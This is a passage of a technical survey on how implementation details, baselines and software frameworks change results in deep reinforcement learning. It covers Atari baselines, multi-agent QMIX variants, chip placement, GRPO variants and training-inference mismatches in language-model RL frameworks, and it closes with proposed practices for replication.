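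The number to test is how much the large network's advantage differs between the programs:

$$D = (\text{large} - \text{small})_{\text{old program}} - (\text{large} - \text{small})_{\text{new program}}$$

Testing each advantage separately is not enough to tell whether the two programs give different results. Suppose the large network leads by 1,000 points in the old program and by 800 in the new one, and both estimates have an uncertainty of ±900. Only the lead in the old program is significant, even though the two leads differ by just 200 points.

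D combines four averages instead of two, so its estimate has twice the variance of an ordinary comparison. Each group therefore needs twice as many runs, or about 31.4σ²/D². If the standard deviation between runs is 1,000 points and the advantage differs by 1,000 points between programs, each group needs about 32 runs, or 128 agents across the four groups. This is far more than five runs per value, and it covers only one pair of networks.

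### SimPLe and a better-tuned Rainbow

A published ranking can also change when the learning code stays the same. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, an algorithm that trains one network to predict a game's next screen and reward, then uses PPO to train an agent inside this learned simulation. The aim was to learn from about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play. In the paper's comparison on 26 games, SimPLe was much more data-efficient than Rainbow.

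The team had tuned Rainbow for the comparison only on Pong, with up to a million interactions, ten times as many as in the final test. They tried 12 combinations of three settings. With the winning combination, Rainbow collected 20,000 steps before training and then updated its network once every four steps, which allows only about 20,000 updates in 100,000 interactions.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, trained Rainbow more on the same amount of play. They started training after 1,600 steps and updated the network at every step, which allows about five times as many updates. They also increased the number of steps of real rewards in each learning target from 3 to 20. They made no other changes for data efficiency and did not tune the algorithm exhaustively.

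Averaged over five runs, this version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 interactions and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, because it trained on 3.2 million stored samples while SimPLe generated 15.2 million simulated ones.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, independently reached a similar conclusion using Rainbow with eight updates per step. SimPLe and this version of Rainbow each won 13 of the 26 games, but Rainbow's median score was over ten percentage points higher. Rainbow trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak argues that SimPLe's gain came from the number of updates per real step, which its simulation raised 126-fold, not from having a model of the game.

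Kielak applied the same test to Episodic Backward Update, another method whose inventors had presented it as more data-efficient. It had beaten the standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN with extra updates on only 14.

Kielak's Rainbow and the SimPLe team's baseline both came from Dopamine, so the new result came from the settings and not from a change of library. Neither repetition reran SimPLe itself. They relied on its published scores and overturned only the claim that it was more efficient than Rainbow. (The two improved Rainbows are the DER and OTR whose published order Agarwal and colleagues later questioned.)

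### QMIX and its successors

In cooperative multi-agent learning, several algorithms reported gains over QMIX by removing a restriction in its design. QMIX estimates a value for each agent's action and combines these into a team value that can never fall when an agent's value rises. This restriction lets each agent choose its own best action and still produce the best joint action, but it prevents QMIX from representing some tasks. For example, if two agents earn 12 when both choose the first action, lose 12 when only one does, and otherwise earn nothing, QMIX may learn the wrong choice.

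*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) found that the newer programs also differed from QMIX in ways unrelated to the restriction. For example, the part of the network that combines the agents' values had 476,000 weights in QPLEX and 41,000 in QMIX. The published rankings were also inconsistent. QPLEX and another algorithm, DOP, beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them, but both lost to it in a third paper.

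Such details mattered a great deal. When the team tuned QMIX for each StarCraft map, its win rate rose from 0% to 100% on one very hard map and from 0% to 93% on another. One change was replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam. Castro cites a study in which the same switch significantly improved DQN.

Hu and colleagues then searched over settings in the same way for every algorithm, chose one general configuration for each, and compared median win rates over five runs.

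| Algorithm | How it treats the restriction | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QMIX | keeps it | 94.9% |
| Qatten | keeps it, with a more elaborate network | 92.7% |
| QPLEX | loosens it | 92.5% |
| VDN | stricter, simply adds the agents' values | 91.2% |
| WQMIX | loosens it further | 90.5% |

Each score is an average over nine hard StarCraft maps and, for every algorithm but Qatten, a simple hunting game. Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its variants, but most of its lead over Qatten and VDN comes from a single map, one of the two they used for tuning. Without that map, the StarCraft averages of QMIX, Qatten and VDN are within half a percentage point of one another. The safer conclusion is that the reported gains over QMIX disappeared once all the algorithms had comparable tuning.

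The team also tested the restriction directly by switching it on and off in two other algorithms, and the versions with it learned faster on these tasks. This doesn't contradict the theoretical objection to QMIX if, as the team argues, QMIX can represent the StarCraft battles, even though it can't represent the two-agent game.

### A reproduced score and a reversed verdict

Sometimes a repetition reproduces the published numbers almost exactly, but the conclusion still depends on how the researchers run the test. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-examined three learned systems that allocate computing resources. One, by Rossi and colleagues, decides how many copies of an online service to run. It is not deep reinforcement learning because it uses a table of values instead of a neural network, but the same evaluation choices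 arise.

Khilji and colleagues used the published simulator to reproduce all six of Rossi's reported measurements to within 0.36%. They then delayed the controller's information by ten seconds and compared the controller with a simple rule, supplied with the simulator, that adds or removes copies at fixed thresholds. Rossi's controller, which keeps learning while it runs, had a cost 965 units lower than the rule's. When the team stopped it from learning, its cost was 234 units higher than the rule's.

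The result reversed without a new implementation. Khilji and colleagues treat the learning version as the valid one because the frozen version failed to reproduce the published cost even without a delay (609 instead of 204). A researcher who tested only a frozen copy, a common way to evaluate trained agents, would have reported the opposite result.

The choice of baseline mattered even more than these figures show. The lead of 965 units was over a simple rule that kept overreacting to outdated information. It shrank to 23 against a controller modelled on the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing services. The Kubernetes-style controller also had a lower cost in the three other conditions, including normal operation.

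Khilji and colleagues also reproduced DeepRM, a neural network that assigns jobs to machines. In their test with 30 seeds, jobs scheduled by their version took on average 36.5 times as long as they would have without waiting, compared with 61.0 times for a standard packing method.

The replication team could not check the best-known result for Decima, a network that schedules jobs made of many dependent steps. Its inventors had reported a 21% gain over tuned scheduling rules on a cluster of 25 machines, but the released code contains only a simulator and lacks the strongest rival method. In the simulator, Decima beat a basic rule by 3.0% and also beat a stronger rule that the team added. The 3.0% gain doesn't refute the 21%, because the two figures come from different comparisons.

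### A disputed replication in chip design

When a replication fails, the original researchers often reply that the new team did not run their method properly. One long dispute of this kind in reinforcement learning concerns chip layout. In 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that their agent could position a chip's large components in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues later rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released, and concluded that it did worse than human experts and simulated annealing, an older search method based on random changes.

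Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the method in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected mainly that the replication had skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips first. In their tests, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also objected that the replication had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, had stopped training too early, had tested older chip technologies, and might have introduced errors by rewriting code.

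Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answer these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, revised through November 2025. They used Google's released code and pre-trained weights, 256 programs to collect training data, twice the suggested amount of training, and designs in newer technology. To check their set-up, they trained the agent on the one test chip that Google has made public and got a better result than Google's own reference run, which makes a faulty set-up much less likely.

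In the new results, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained agent in seven of nine cases and a better overall cost estimate in six, and it used far less computing. The agent had smaller timing violations in six cases. Cheng and colleagues' statement that annealing remains superior therefore holds for most measures but not for timing.

The dispute remains open because nobody outside Google can rerun the original experiment, which used unreleased chip designs. Cheng and colleagues also list differences between the *Nature* paper and the released code, such as how the program decides which components are connected. Goldie and colleagues point out that Google has used the agent's layouts in several generations of its own chips, and that *Nature* upheld the paper after a second review. Production use is good evidence that the method is useful to Google, but it doesn't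 show how the agent compares with a well-tuned annealer on the same designs.

### How to read a failed replication

A failed replication with new code can mean that the original claim is false, that it holds only for one implementation, or that the new code is faulty. Which of these is true is not clear from the new program's results alone, but rerunning the original program in the same set-up narrows the possibilities. The table assumes that both programs have enough runs to detect the effect.

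| Original program, rerun | New program | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| effect | effect | The claim holds in both programs |
| effect | no effect | The claim depends on the implementation, or the new code is faulty |
| no effect | no effect | The original result was due to chance or an older set-up |
| no effect | effect | The claim may be right, but something in the rerun differs from the original study |

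*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies networks that represent data in a curved space, reports difficulty reproducing the 2023 results it builds on. It attributes this to missing random seeds in the original code, a different implementation of the geometry, and newer versions of Python and PyTorch. Missing seeds prevent anyone from repeating a run exactly, but they would not make the average of many runs consistently higher or lower. The geometry implementation or the newer software could do that, but the paper does not test them separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

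If only the original program shows the effect, the next step is to look for a fault in the new one. A good check is to see whether the new program reproduces a known result unrelated to the disputed claim, as Cheng and colleagues did with Google's test chip. Omi and colleagues instead ran the original CQL code to check their own. A match on one task doesn't rule out a difference on others, like the one between Baselines and CleanRL on Chopper Command.

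If the new program passes such checks and still shows no effect, the effect probably depends on something in the original code that the paper left out. That may be a bug or a useful detail that seemed too minor to report. Researchers can find it by moving details from one program to the other, one at a time, until the effect appears or disappears. If the effect does come from an unreported detail, a paper that credits the gain to its learning rule is wrong about the cause, even if its scores are accurate.

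## Differences between frameworks that train language models by reinforcement learning

Changing the code can also change the results when the agent is a language model. Practitioners usually train these models with a framework, a code base that samples answers from the model, scores them and updates the weights. Frameworks include ready-made learning rules, as Stable Baselines3 and RLlib do for games and robots.

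The agent's actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its observation is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. When the answer is complete, the program scores it, often with 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Earlier work often used PPO with rewards learned from human preferences, an approach called RLHF. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024) lists the implementation choices in such a program, much as the ICLR Blog Track post does for games and robots.

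### How GRPO compares answers

In October 2026, all seven frameworks that Pan studied offered GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no value network. To judge an answer, the program samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, give the advantage of answer i as

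$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer i and std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The program then calculates PPO's clipped objective for each token, with the token's new and old probabilities in the ratio. If ℓ<sub>i,t</sub> is the result for token t of answer i, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in that answer, training maximises

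$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\ell_{1,1}+\dots+\ell_{1,n_1}}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{\ell_{G,1}+\dots+\ell_{G,n_G}}{n_G}\right)$$

If the model solves a prompt in four of eight attempts, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If it succeeds only once in eight attempts, the correct answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This could happen on every prompt if the sampler mistakenly reused one random seed within each group, because it would generate the same answer eight times.

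### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer are both wrong, each with an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by writing more. For correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

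An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account. A related training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that divides every answer by the same fixed number to remove the bias. Another popular variant, DAPO, averages over all the tokens in the batch. The table shows how much weight one token gets under each rule if the batch contains only the two answers above.

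| Length rule | Token in the 100-token answer | Token in the 400-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO: average within each answer, then across answers | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| DAPO: average over all tokens | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dr. GRPO: divide by a fixed length (here 1,000), then average across answers | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

In this batch, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, and the Adam optimiser would cancel most of it. They differ more over a longer run, because DAPO's weight per token changes with the total length of each batch.

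Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, according to *What Broke & Why*. That division doubles the advantages on a prompt that the model solves in half of its attempts and triples them on one that it solves once in eight attempts. The division therefore gives extra weight to very hard prompts and, by the same arithmetic, to very easy ones. In *Rollout Cards*, a 2026 audit of training and evaluation code, Masters, Liu and Albrecht omit this change and describe Dr. GRPO only as a correction of the length rule.

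They also cite Dr. GRPO's gains as evidence of how much a length rule can matter. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 maths competition problems, a model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 7.3 points higher than SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 points higher than Prime-Zero-7B. But other projects trained those two models, so the gaps include the effects of everything else those projects did differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that the main benefit of the change itself is better token efficiency, meaning that the model needs fewer tokens for comparable results.

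Some conclusions hold across GRPO variants. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones. GRPO's length bias could have distorted this comparison, so the researchers repeated it with Dr. GRPO's correction and found the same trends.

*TIER* (2026) trained one model each with standard GRPO, a batch-normalised GRPO and DAPO, using the same reward, starting model and hyperparameters. DAPO learned fastest, and standard GRPO plateaued before its reward jumped, but all three reached high rewards within 500 steps. The paper concluded that the design of the reward, not the algorithm, drives performance, but the experiment cannot show this because it used only one reward design. It does suggest that the choice among these variants affects how training progresses more than the final training reward. With only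 one run each, though, the differences in speed could be due to chance.

### Variants, option names and defaults

A paper that reports only "we used GRPO" doesn't specify which variant. Masters and colleagues found five variants in a single configuration file of TRL, Hugging Face's framework. Four are loss types: `grpo`, `dr_grpo`, `dapo` and `bnpo`. The fifth is a switch that controls whether the program computes the probability ratio for each token or for the whole answer.

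A framework option named after a published method may implement only part of it. DAPO averages the loss over tokens, raises the upper clipping limit, and skips prompts on which every answer earns the same reward. In Pan's list, which matches the option names in the seven frameworks to published methods, TRL's `dapo` loss covers only the averaging. The clipping limit is a separate setting, and TRL was the only one of the seven with no listed option for skipping such prompts.

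Dr. GRPO has the same problem. The table sorts the options that Pan lists for it by what their names suggest they control.

| Framework | Length rule | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRL | `dr_grpo` | `scale_rewards` |
| verl | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` |
| OpenRLHF | `dr_grpo` | `no_std_norm` |
| AReaL | `drgrpo`, an example configuration | same configuration |
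| ROLL | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | none listed |
| slime | none listed | `disable_grpo_std_normalization` |
| NeMo-RL | none listed | none listed |

Dr. GRPO changes both the length rule and the use of the standard deviation, but the option that Pan lists for it changes only the length rule in ROLL and only the use of the standard deviation in slime. Each framework may offer the other change under an option that Pan did not match to Dr. GRPO.

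Papers also use the names of these learning rules inconsistently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) calls its rule GRPO, but the rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer, so it is Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls its rule RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers. In a group of eight, this gives 8/7 times the difference from the group's average. The paper's settings also divide by the standard deviation, so its RLOO uses GRPO's advantage times a constant, combined with DAPO's averaging over tokens. By formula, this RLOO is closer to standard GRPO than the rule that Ke and colleagues call GRPO.

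Defaults change over time too. Pan counted 426 times that developers of the seven frameworks added or removed an option or changed its default. In August 2025, TRL's developers made averaging over tokens the default, so the same GRPO script could follow a different length rule after an update. TRL's default for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, is zero.

In NeMo-RL, Nvidia's framework, such a change reached users without a new setting. In June 2025 a developer added a correction to the gradient of the KL penalty as an option, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix applied the correction to every run that uses the penalty.

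The people who invent a method rarely write the versions that most users run. Pan looked at recent methods that three or more frameworks include, and counted 70 cases in which a framework added one. The method's authors wrote the code in six cases, and named people outside the author list wrote it in 40. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had their method added to any of the seven frameworks.

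### Failed rewards

Frameworks also handle failures differently. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 repositories, 15 of them reinforcement learning frameworks. None of the 50 reports the number of failed runs alongside the score. They placed all 15 frameworks in their two worst categories, where failures can change a result or be left out of it without a visible count.

The verifiers framework counts an error in the reward function as a reward of 0. Suppose three answers earn 1, 1 and 0, and the reward function crashes on a fourth. The average is then 0.5, and the fourth answer gets an advantage of −0.5 before any scaling, as if it were wrong. A program that discarded the fourth answer would also train the model differently on the other three, because the average would be 0.67. The correct answers would get +0.33 instead of +0.5, and the wrong one −0.67 instead of −0.5.

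Other frameworks do discard failures. For example, rllm drops episodes that contain no valid record of what the agent did. Trinity-RFT marks timed-out episodes as failed, but the code that passes episodes to training never checks the mark.

Masters and colleagues contrast verifiers with TRL, where a reward function that returns nothing produces a missing value instead of a zero. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because TRL skips missing values when it sums each answer's rewards, and the sum is zero if every value is missing. Returning nothing is also different from crashing. The audit covers how each program treats a failure but not how often failures happen, so it cannot show how much these rules change trained models.

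### Two engines for one model

Most of these frameworks run two implementations of the language model at once. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly. A training program, often built on Hugging Face's Transformers library, then recomputes the probability of every token and updates the weights. In practice, the two give different probabilities even with identical weights.

Ke and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. The engines may store or round numbers differently, use different routines for the same operation, or add numbers in a different order. Rounding matters because both engines usually keep numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant decimal digits. In decimal, for example, when 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 is computed to two significant digits, rounding after each multiplication gives 2.0 and then 2.8, while rounding only at the end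 gives 2.7.

GRPO is an on-policy method, so its update assumes that the answers come from the policy being trained. If the engine that generates the answers and the engine that trains the model compute different probabilities, the answers come from a slightly different policy, and training becomes off-policy. Clipping doesn't detect this mismatch in the program that Ke and colleagues used, because the program computes both the old and the new probabilities with the training engine. The ratio between them therefore starts at 1 however much the two engines differ.

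The training and inference engines assign slightly different probabilities to each token, and these differences accumulate over an answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, Ke and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of a token's probability differs by 0.00065 on average. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 0.65, so the training engine would give a typical answer only about half the probability that the inference engine gave it.

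One remedy for the mismatch is truncated importance sampling, which reweights tokens by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities and caps the weight. According to Pan, TRL turns this on by default when vLLM generates the answers, while five of the other frameworks offer it as an option. If two researchers both run "GRPO with vLLM", one may therefore correct for the mismatch while the other does not.

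The training and inference engines can even process different text. Masters and colleagues describe a problem that users of verl, ByteDance's framework, had when training Qwen3-4B. The training side inserted empty markers for the model's reasoning into earlier turns of a conversation, and these markers were absent from the text the inference engine had processed. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the record of which tokens the model had written by tens of tokens. Six users reproduced the fault.

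Public reports suggest that the mismatch between the engines is a real problem for users. Pan screened 7,075 discussions from the seven frameworks and found 48 that report a training failure. Users blamed the mismatch in 12 of these, more than any other named cause, and described a collapse without naming a cause in 23.

### The rounding experiment

Ke and colleagues tested how small a difference can make training collapse. They first changed only whether each engine ran in compiled mode, which merges several operations into one, or in eager mode, which runs them one by one. Merged operations can keep intermediate results in 32-bit format, while separate operations round them to the less precise BF16. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode, but when the modes differed, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

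The team inspected the merged operations and found three places in the Qwen models where the training and inference engines rounded at different points: the encoding of each token's position (the RoPE path), an activation function (SwiGLU), and the normalisation of the signal between layers (residual RMSNorm). They changed the training engine to keep intermediate values in 32-bit precision in these places, as the inference engine did, and left the learning rule and the inference engine unchanged.

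They then measured the gap between the engines at fixed weights for every combination of the three changes. The table shows the average gap per token (multiplied by 10,000) for three models and whether they trained stably.

| Change to the training engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 | collapsed |
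| RoPE path | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 | stable |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 | not tested |
| Residual RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 | not tested |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 | stable |

For the training runs, the team added a fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base. All four models trained on a subset of maths problems and were tested on problems from AIME 2025. Without any change, every model improved and then lost accuracy. None collapsed when the team aligned only the RoPE path, aligned all three places, or used a single program for both jobs. The RoPE change alone added only 0.9% to 2% to the time for each training computation. The pattern held in all four models, and again for the 1.5B model on a second set of maths problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all four models belong to the Qwen family, and the team deliberately left out the corrections that many frameworks offer, so other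 set-ups may be less fragile.

The size of the gap alone does not predict whether training will collapse. Aligning the RoPE path in Qwen3-1.7B shrank the gap by only 3.4%, yet training became stable. Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed with a gap of 3.76, while the other two models in the table trained stably after alignment with larger gaps. Higher precision can also widen the gap, as 32-bit SwiGLU did in two of the three models.

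Liu and colleagues also found that training tolerates some mismatch. They penalised disagreement between the engines only above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, scores improved and then fell. Penalising every small disagreement slowed learning, while ignoring large ones risked a collapse. A researcher who switches frameworks may therefore see no effect, or see a run fail for a reason not found in any paper's pseudocode.

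### Repeat runs and comparisons across frameworks

Some pipelines are less fragile. The OpenThoughts-Agent project (Raoof et al.) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal and fix software. The team compared three training runs that differed only in when they saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. Average scores were within 1.6 percentage points of one another on the core benchmarks and within 2.0 points on held-out benchmarks. By comparison, the choice of training tasks changed the average by 7.6 points.

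Scores varied more on individual benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three models scored 8.6%, 12.4% and 13.5%. The agreement also depends on when the team stopped. In the main run, the average reward peaked near 0.51 and later fell to about 0.13, and the team used a copy saved before the fall. The three runs show that one code base can give stable averages up to that point. They all used the same extended version of the SkyRL framework, so they provide no evidence about other frameworks.

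Some direct comparisons measure speed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reported that verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on an internal company task, while TRL processed 1,854. On a public set of school maths problems, verl was about twice as fast as TRL. OpenRLHF's developers reported that one pass through the same maths problems took 1,657 seconds in OpenRLHF and 5,189 in TRL, with identical hardware and hyperparameters. These differences affect what a team can train, but they don't show whether the resulting models are equally good.

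*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) provides the closest test of whether a finding carries over between frameworks. It compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on answers it wrote itself. It made the comparison in two versions of verl, with a different distillation program in each, and again in Tinker, a training library from Thinking Machines Lab. In both versions of verl, GRPO scored higher than every distillation run at every amount of computing checked, and it was also more efficient in Tinker.

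This is evidence for the weaker form of the interchangeability assumption, in which rankings stay the same when the code changes. But the Tinker runs differed in model family and size as well as framework, so they test the finding's generality more than the effect of the framework. The evidence is also limited because GRPO led clearly at every point in verl, and Janssens's rankings too held up best when the lead was clear.

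None of these studies trained the same model with the same method in two frameworks and then compared what it had learned. Such a test would need the same starting model, data, reward, length rule and correction for the engine mismatch in both frameworks. It would also need a single program to score all the models. Masters and colleagues note that one evaluation program gave LLaMA-65B 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while another gave the same weights 48.8%.

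Comparing two frameworks would take a lot of compute, mainly because of the number of runs needed. The three OpenThoughts-Agent runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the core benchmarks. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap would require about ten runs per framework. The project's main run took 46 hours on 24 GPUs, so 20 such runs would need about 22,000 GPU hours, more than twice as many as Hundal and colleagues used for all five PPO libraries on 56 Atari games.

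## Proposed practices for comparisons and replications

Large comparisons of libraries take thousands of GPU hours, but most practices that researchers recommend need much less compute. Some prevent differences between implementations from affecting a comparison, and others make those differences visible to readers.

### Naming the code and defining the task

Janssens recommends that papers report all hyperparameters, all implementation details and the source of the implementation. Castro also asks for library versions and open code. This takes little more than a page in an appendix. The list that hexonfox posted for the Atari study of PPO is a good example, with 42 settings, 13 of which describe the environment and its wrappers.

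Even so, a reader could not have predicted the study's discrepancies from this list. It includes the 108,000-frame limit, which Baselines did not apply, and a value-clipping range of 0.1, which has a different effect in RLlib than in Baselines. It also omits the library versions. A list of settings records what the researchers intended, so readers also need the code that ran. Huang and colleagues describe a CleanRL tool that takes a run in Open RL Benchmark and prints the commands to rebuild the software environment, download the script and start it with the original seed.

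Castro mainly proposes that papers state how the mathematical problem corresponds to the program. For PPO on Breakout, a paper might say that the agent observes the last four processed screens, that losing a life ends a training episode, and that training uses clipped rewards but the reported score uses unclipped ones. It would also give the discount factors for training (0.99) and scoring (1, meaning no discount). Castro wants every algorithm in a comparison to be scored with the same discount factor.

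He also asks researchers to justify the length of their experiments, because published Atari experiments range from 400,000 to 200 million frames and the ranking of algorithms can depend on the length. His experiments show that such choices affect DQN's scores. They don't test whether papers that state these choices are easier to replicate, but stating them takes so little effort that the practice hardly needs such evidence.

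### Checking a baseline against published scores

A faulty baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Before using a baseline, researchers can check that it reaches the scores published for the original program. CleanRL's documentation page *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* includes such a check for three simple tasks.

| Task | CleanRL | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 492.4 ± 13.1 | 497.5 ± 4.0 |
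| Acrobot | −89.9 ± 6.3 | −81.8 ± 5.6 |
| MountainCar | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −200.0 ± 0.0 |

The scores match most closely on MountainCar, but this match is the least informative because neither program learned the task. The agent loses a point per step and the episode stops after 200 steps, so −200 is the worst possible score. A check is useful only on tasks that the original program can learn.

A check like this would have exposed the largest discrepancies in the Atari study. RLlib scored −19.9 on Pong, while the PPO paper reports 20.7. Tianshou's PPO scored 20.8 on Pong and 20.4 on Breakout in the study, while its developers report 20.3 and 283. The close match on Pong and the large gap on Breakout fit the explanation that the study recorded clipped rewards for Tianshou.

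The result of a check also depends on which published score researchers compare against. Tianshou's benchmark page lists its Breakout score of 283 beside 114.3 for Baselines, which makes Tianshou look more than twice as good. But the 114.3 comes from a 2018 revision of Baselines. The final version scored about 409 in the ICLR Blog Track team's runs, which makes Tianshou look about 30% worse. According to the benchmark page, its table cannot show which implementation is better, because the hyperparameters and the way of measuring reward differ.

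### Building a method and its baseline in the same code

If a new method and its baseline share all their code except the part that is new, a quirk of the shared code affects both. This avoids the problem in the network-defence study by Wolk and colleagues, where one of the six agents came from a different library, so differences in its results could come from the library instead of the algorithm. The best evidence for sharing code is Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of PPO and TRPO, in which much of PPO's lead disappeared once both programs had the same additions.

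To compare methods in shared code, researchers often have to rewrite a competing method in their own code. The rewritten version may be worse than the original, so they should check its scores too. Shared code also doesn't guarantee equal tuning. The Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper lost to SimPLe largely because of its settings, and changing them was enough to reverse the result.

Shared code can also reduce the computation needed for a comparison. When Huang and colleagues tested Monte Carlo targets in PPO, they used existing Stable Baselines3 runs as the baseline and trained only the modified version, which took 45 runs instead of 90. This works only if the old runs are still comparable, since a change of hardware or simulator could be mistaken for an effect of the modification.

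### The cost of comparing whole libraries

Hundal and colleagues recommend that library developers regularly compare their implementations with those in other libraries. Developers could automate this with continuous integration, a system that runs tests whenever someone changes the code, but each test would require a lot of computation.

The study ran each of five libraries five times on each of 56 games, for a total of 1,400 runs. It used about 10,000 GPU hours, or roughly seven hours per run. The true time per run is probably lower, because the total may include runs that the team repeated after changing the code. The team's eight GPUs would have needed 52 days of continuous work. The table uses the same rate to estimate the GPU hours that other tests would need.

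| Test | Runs | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One library on three games, five runs each | 15 | 110 |
| One library on five games, five runs each | 25 | 180 |
| One library on 56 games, compared with stored results from the others | 280 | 2,000 |
| Five libraries on 56 games | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| Two libraries on 56 games, with enough runs to show equivalence on each game | 7,728 | 55,000 |

The last row assumes that runs vary by 20% of the average score and that the researchers accept a margin of 10%. The equivalence formula then requires 69 runs per library on each game.

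Two recommendations conflict because of the number of runs they require. Hundal and colleagues recommend large sets of environments and rely on the stratified bootstrap to keep the number of runs per game low. But the bootstrap saves runs only when researchers combine scores from many games. Castro recommends paying less attention to combined scores and analysing each game separately, which takes far more runs.

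### Testing single functions

Developers can also test one function at a time by giving two libraries the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Suppose an episode reaches its time limit after three steps. Each reward is 1, the value network estimates 50 for every state, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95. The advantage of the first action is 1.4 if the program treats the limit as a truncation and −42.4 if it treats the limit as a real ending. This test needs no training, takes a fraction of a second and identifies the code responsible.

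Function tests cover less than full training runs, however. Hundal and colleagues note that libraries divide their code differently and expose different settings, so only some functions have a counterpart in another library. CleanRL keeps PPO in one file with few functions, so a tester may find no separate function to call.

Faults can also lie outside the learning code. Hundal and colleagues traced two of the three inconsistencies they investigated, the frame limit and the gradient clipping, to external packages. A test of PPO's own functions would have missed the frame limit, the only one of the three that changed the scores. Function tests also cannot show whether a difference in code affects the return, and many differences have no visible effect on it.

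A library could therefore run function tests on every change to its code, train on a few games every week, and save the 2,000-hour comparison for major releases.

### Documenting known differences

Hundal and colleagues also ask developers to list the known differences between their implementations and others. Of the proposals, this would take libraries the least work, and the discussion under hexonfox's report shows why it would help. On the day of the report, the commenter sdpkjc pointed out that Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL handle time limits differently. This information existed before the report, but hexonfox, who had compared the libraries on 56 games, was surprised to learn it.

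A list can include only the differences that developers know about, and someone has to maintain it. When the study appeared, no one had replied to the proposed one-line fix for the frame limit in Baselines, so anyone who installed the original PPO code would also get the fault.

### Publishing the data behind the scores

Papers usually publish learning curves without the data behind them. Huang and colleagues examined some of the field's best-known papers and found that the shaded band around a curve could be the standard deviation, half of it, the full range of the runs or a 95% confidence interval. Some papers didn't say which. Many also smoothed their curves, and few explained how. If papers published their raw data, readers could compute whatever statistic they needed.

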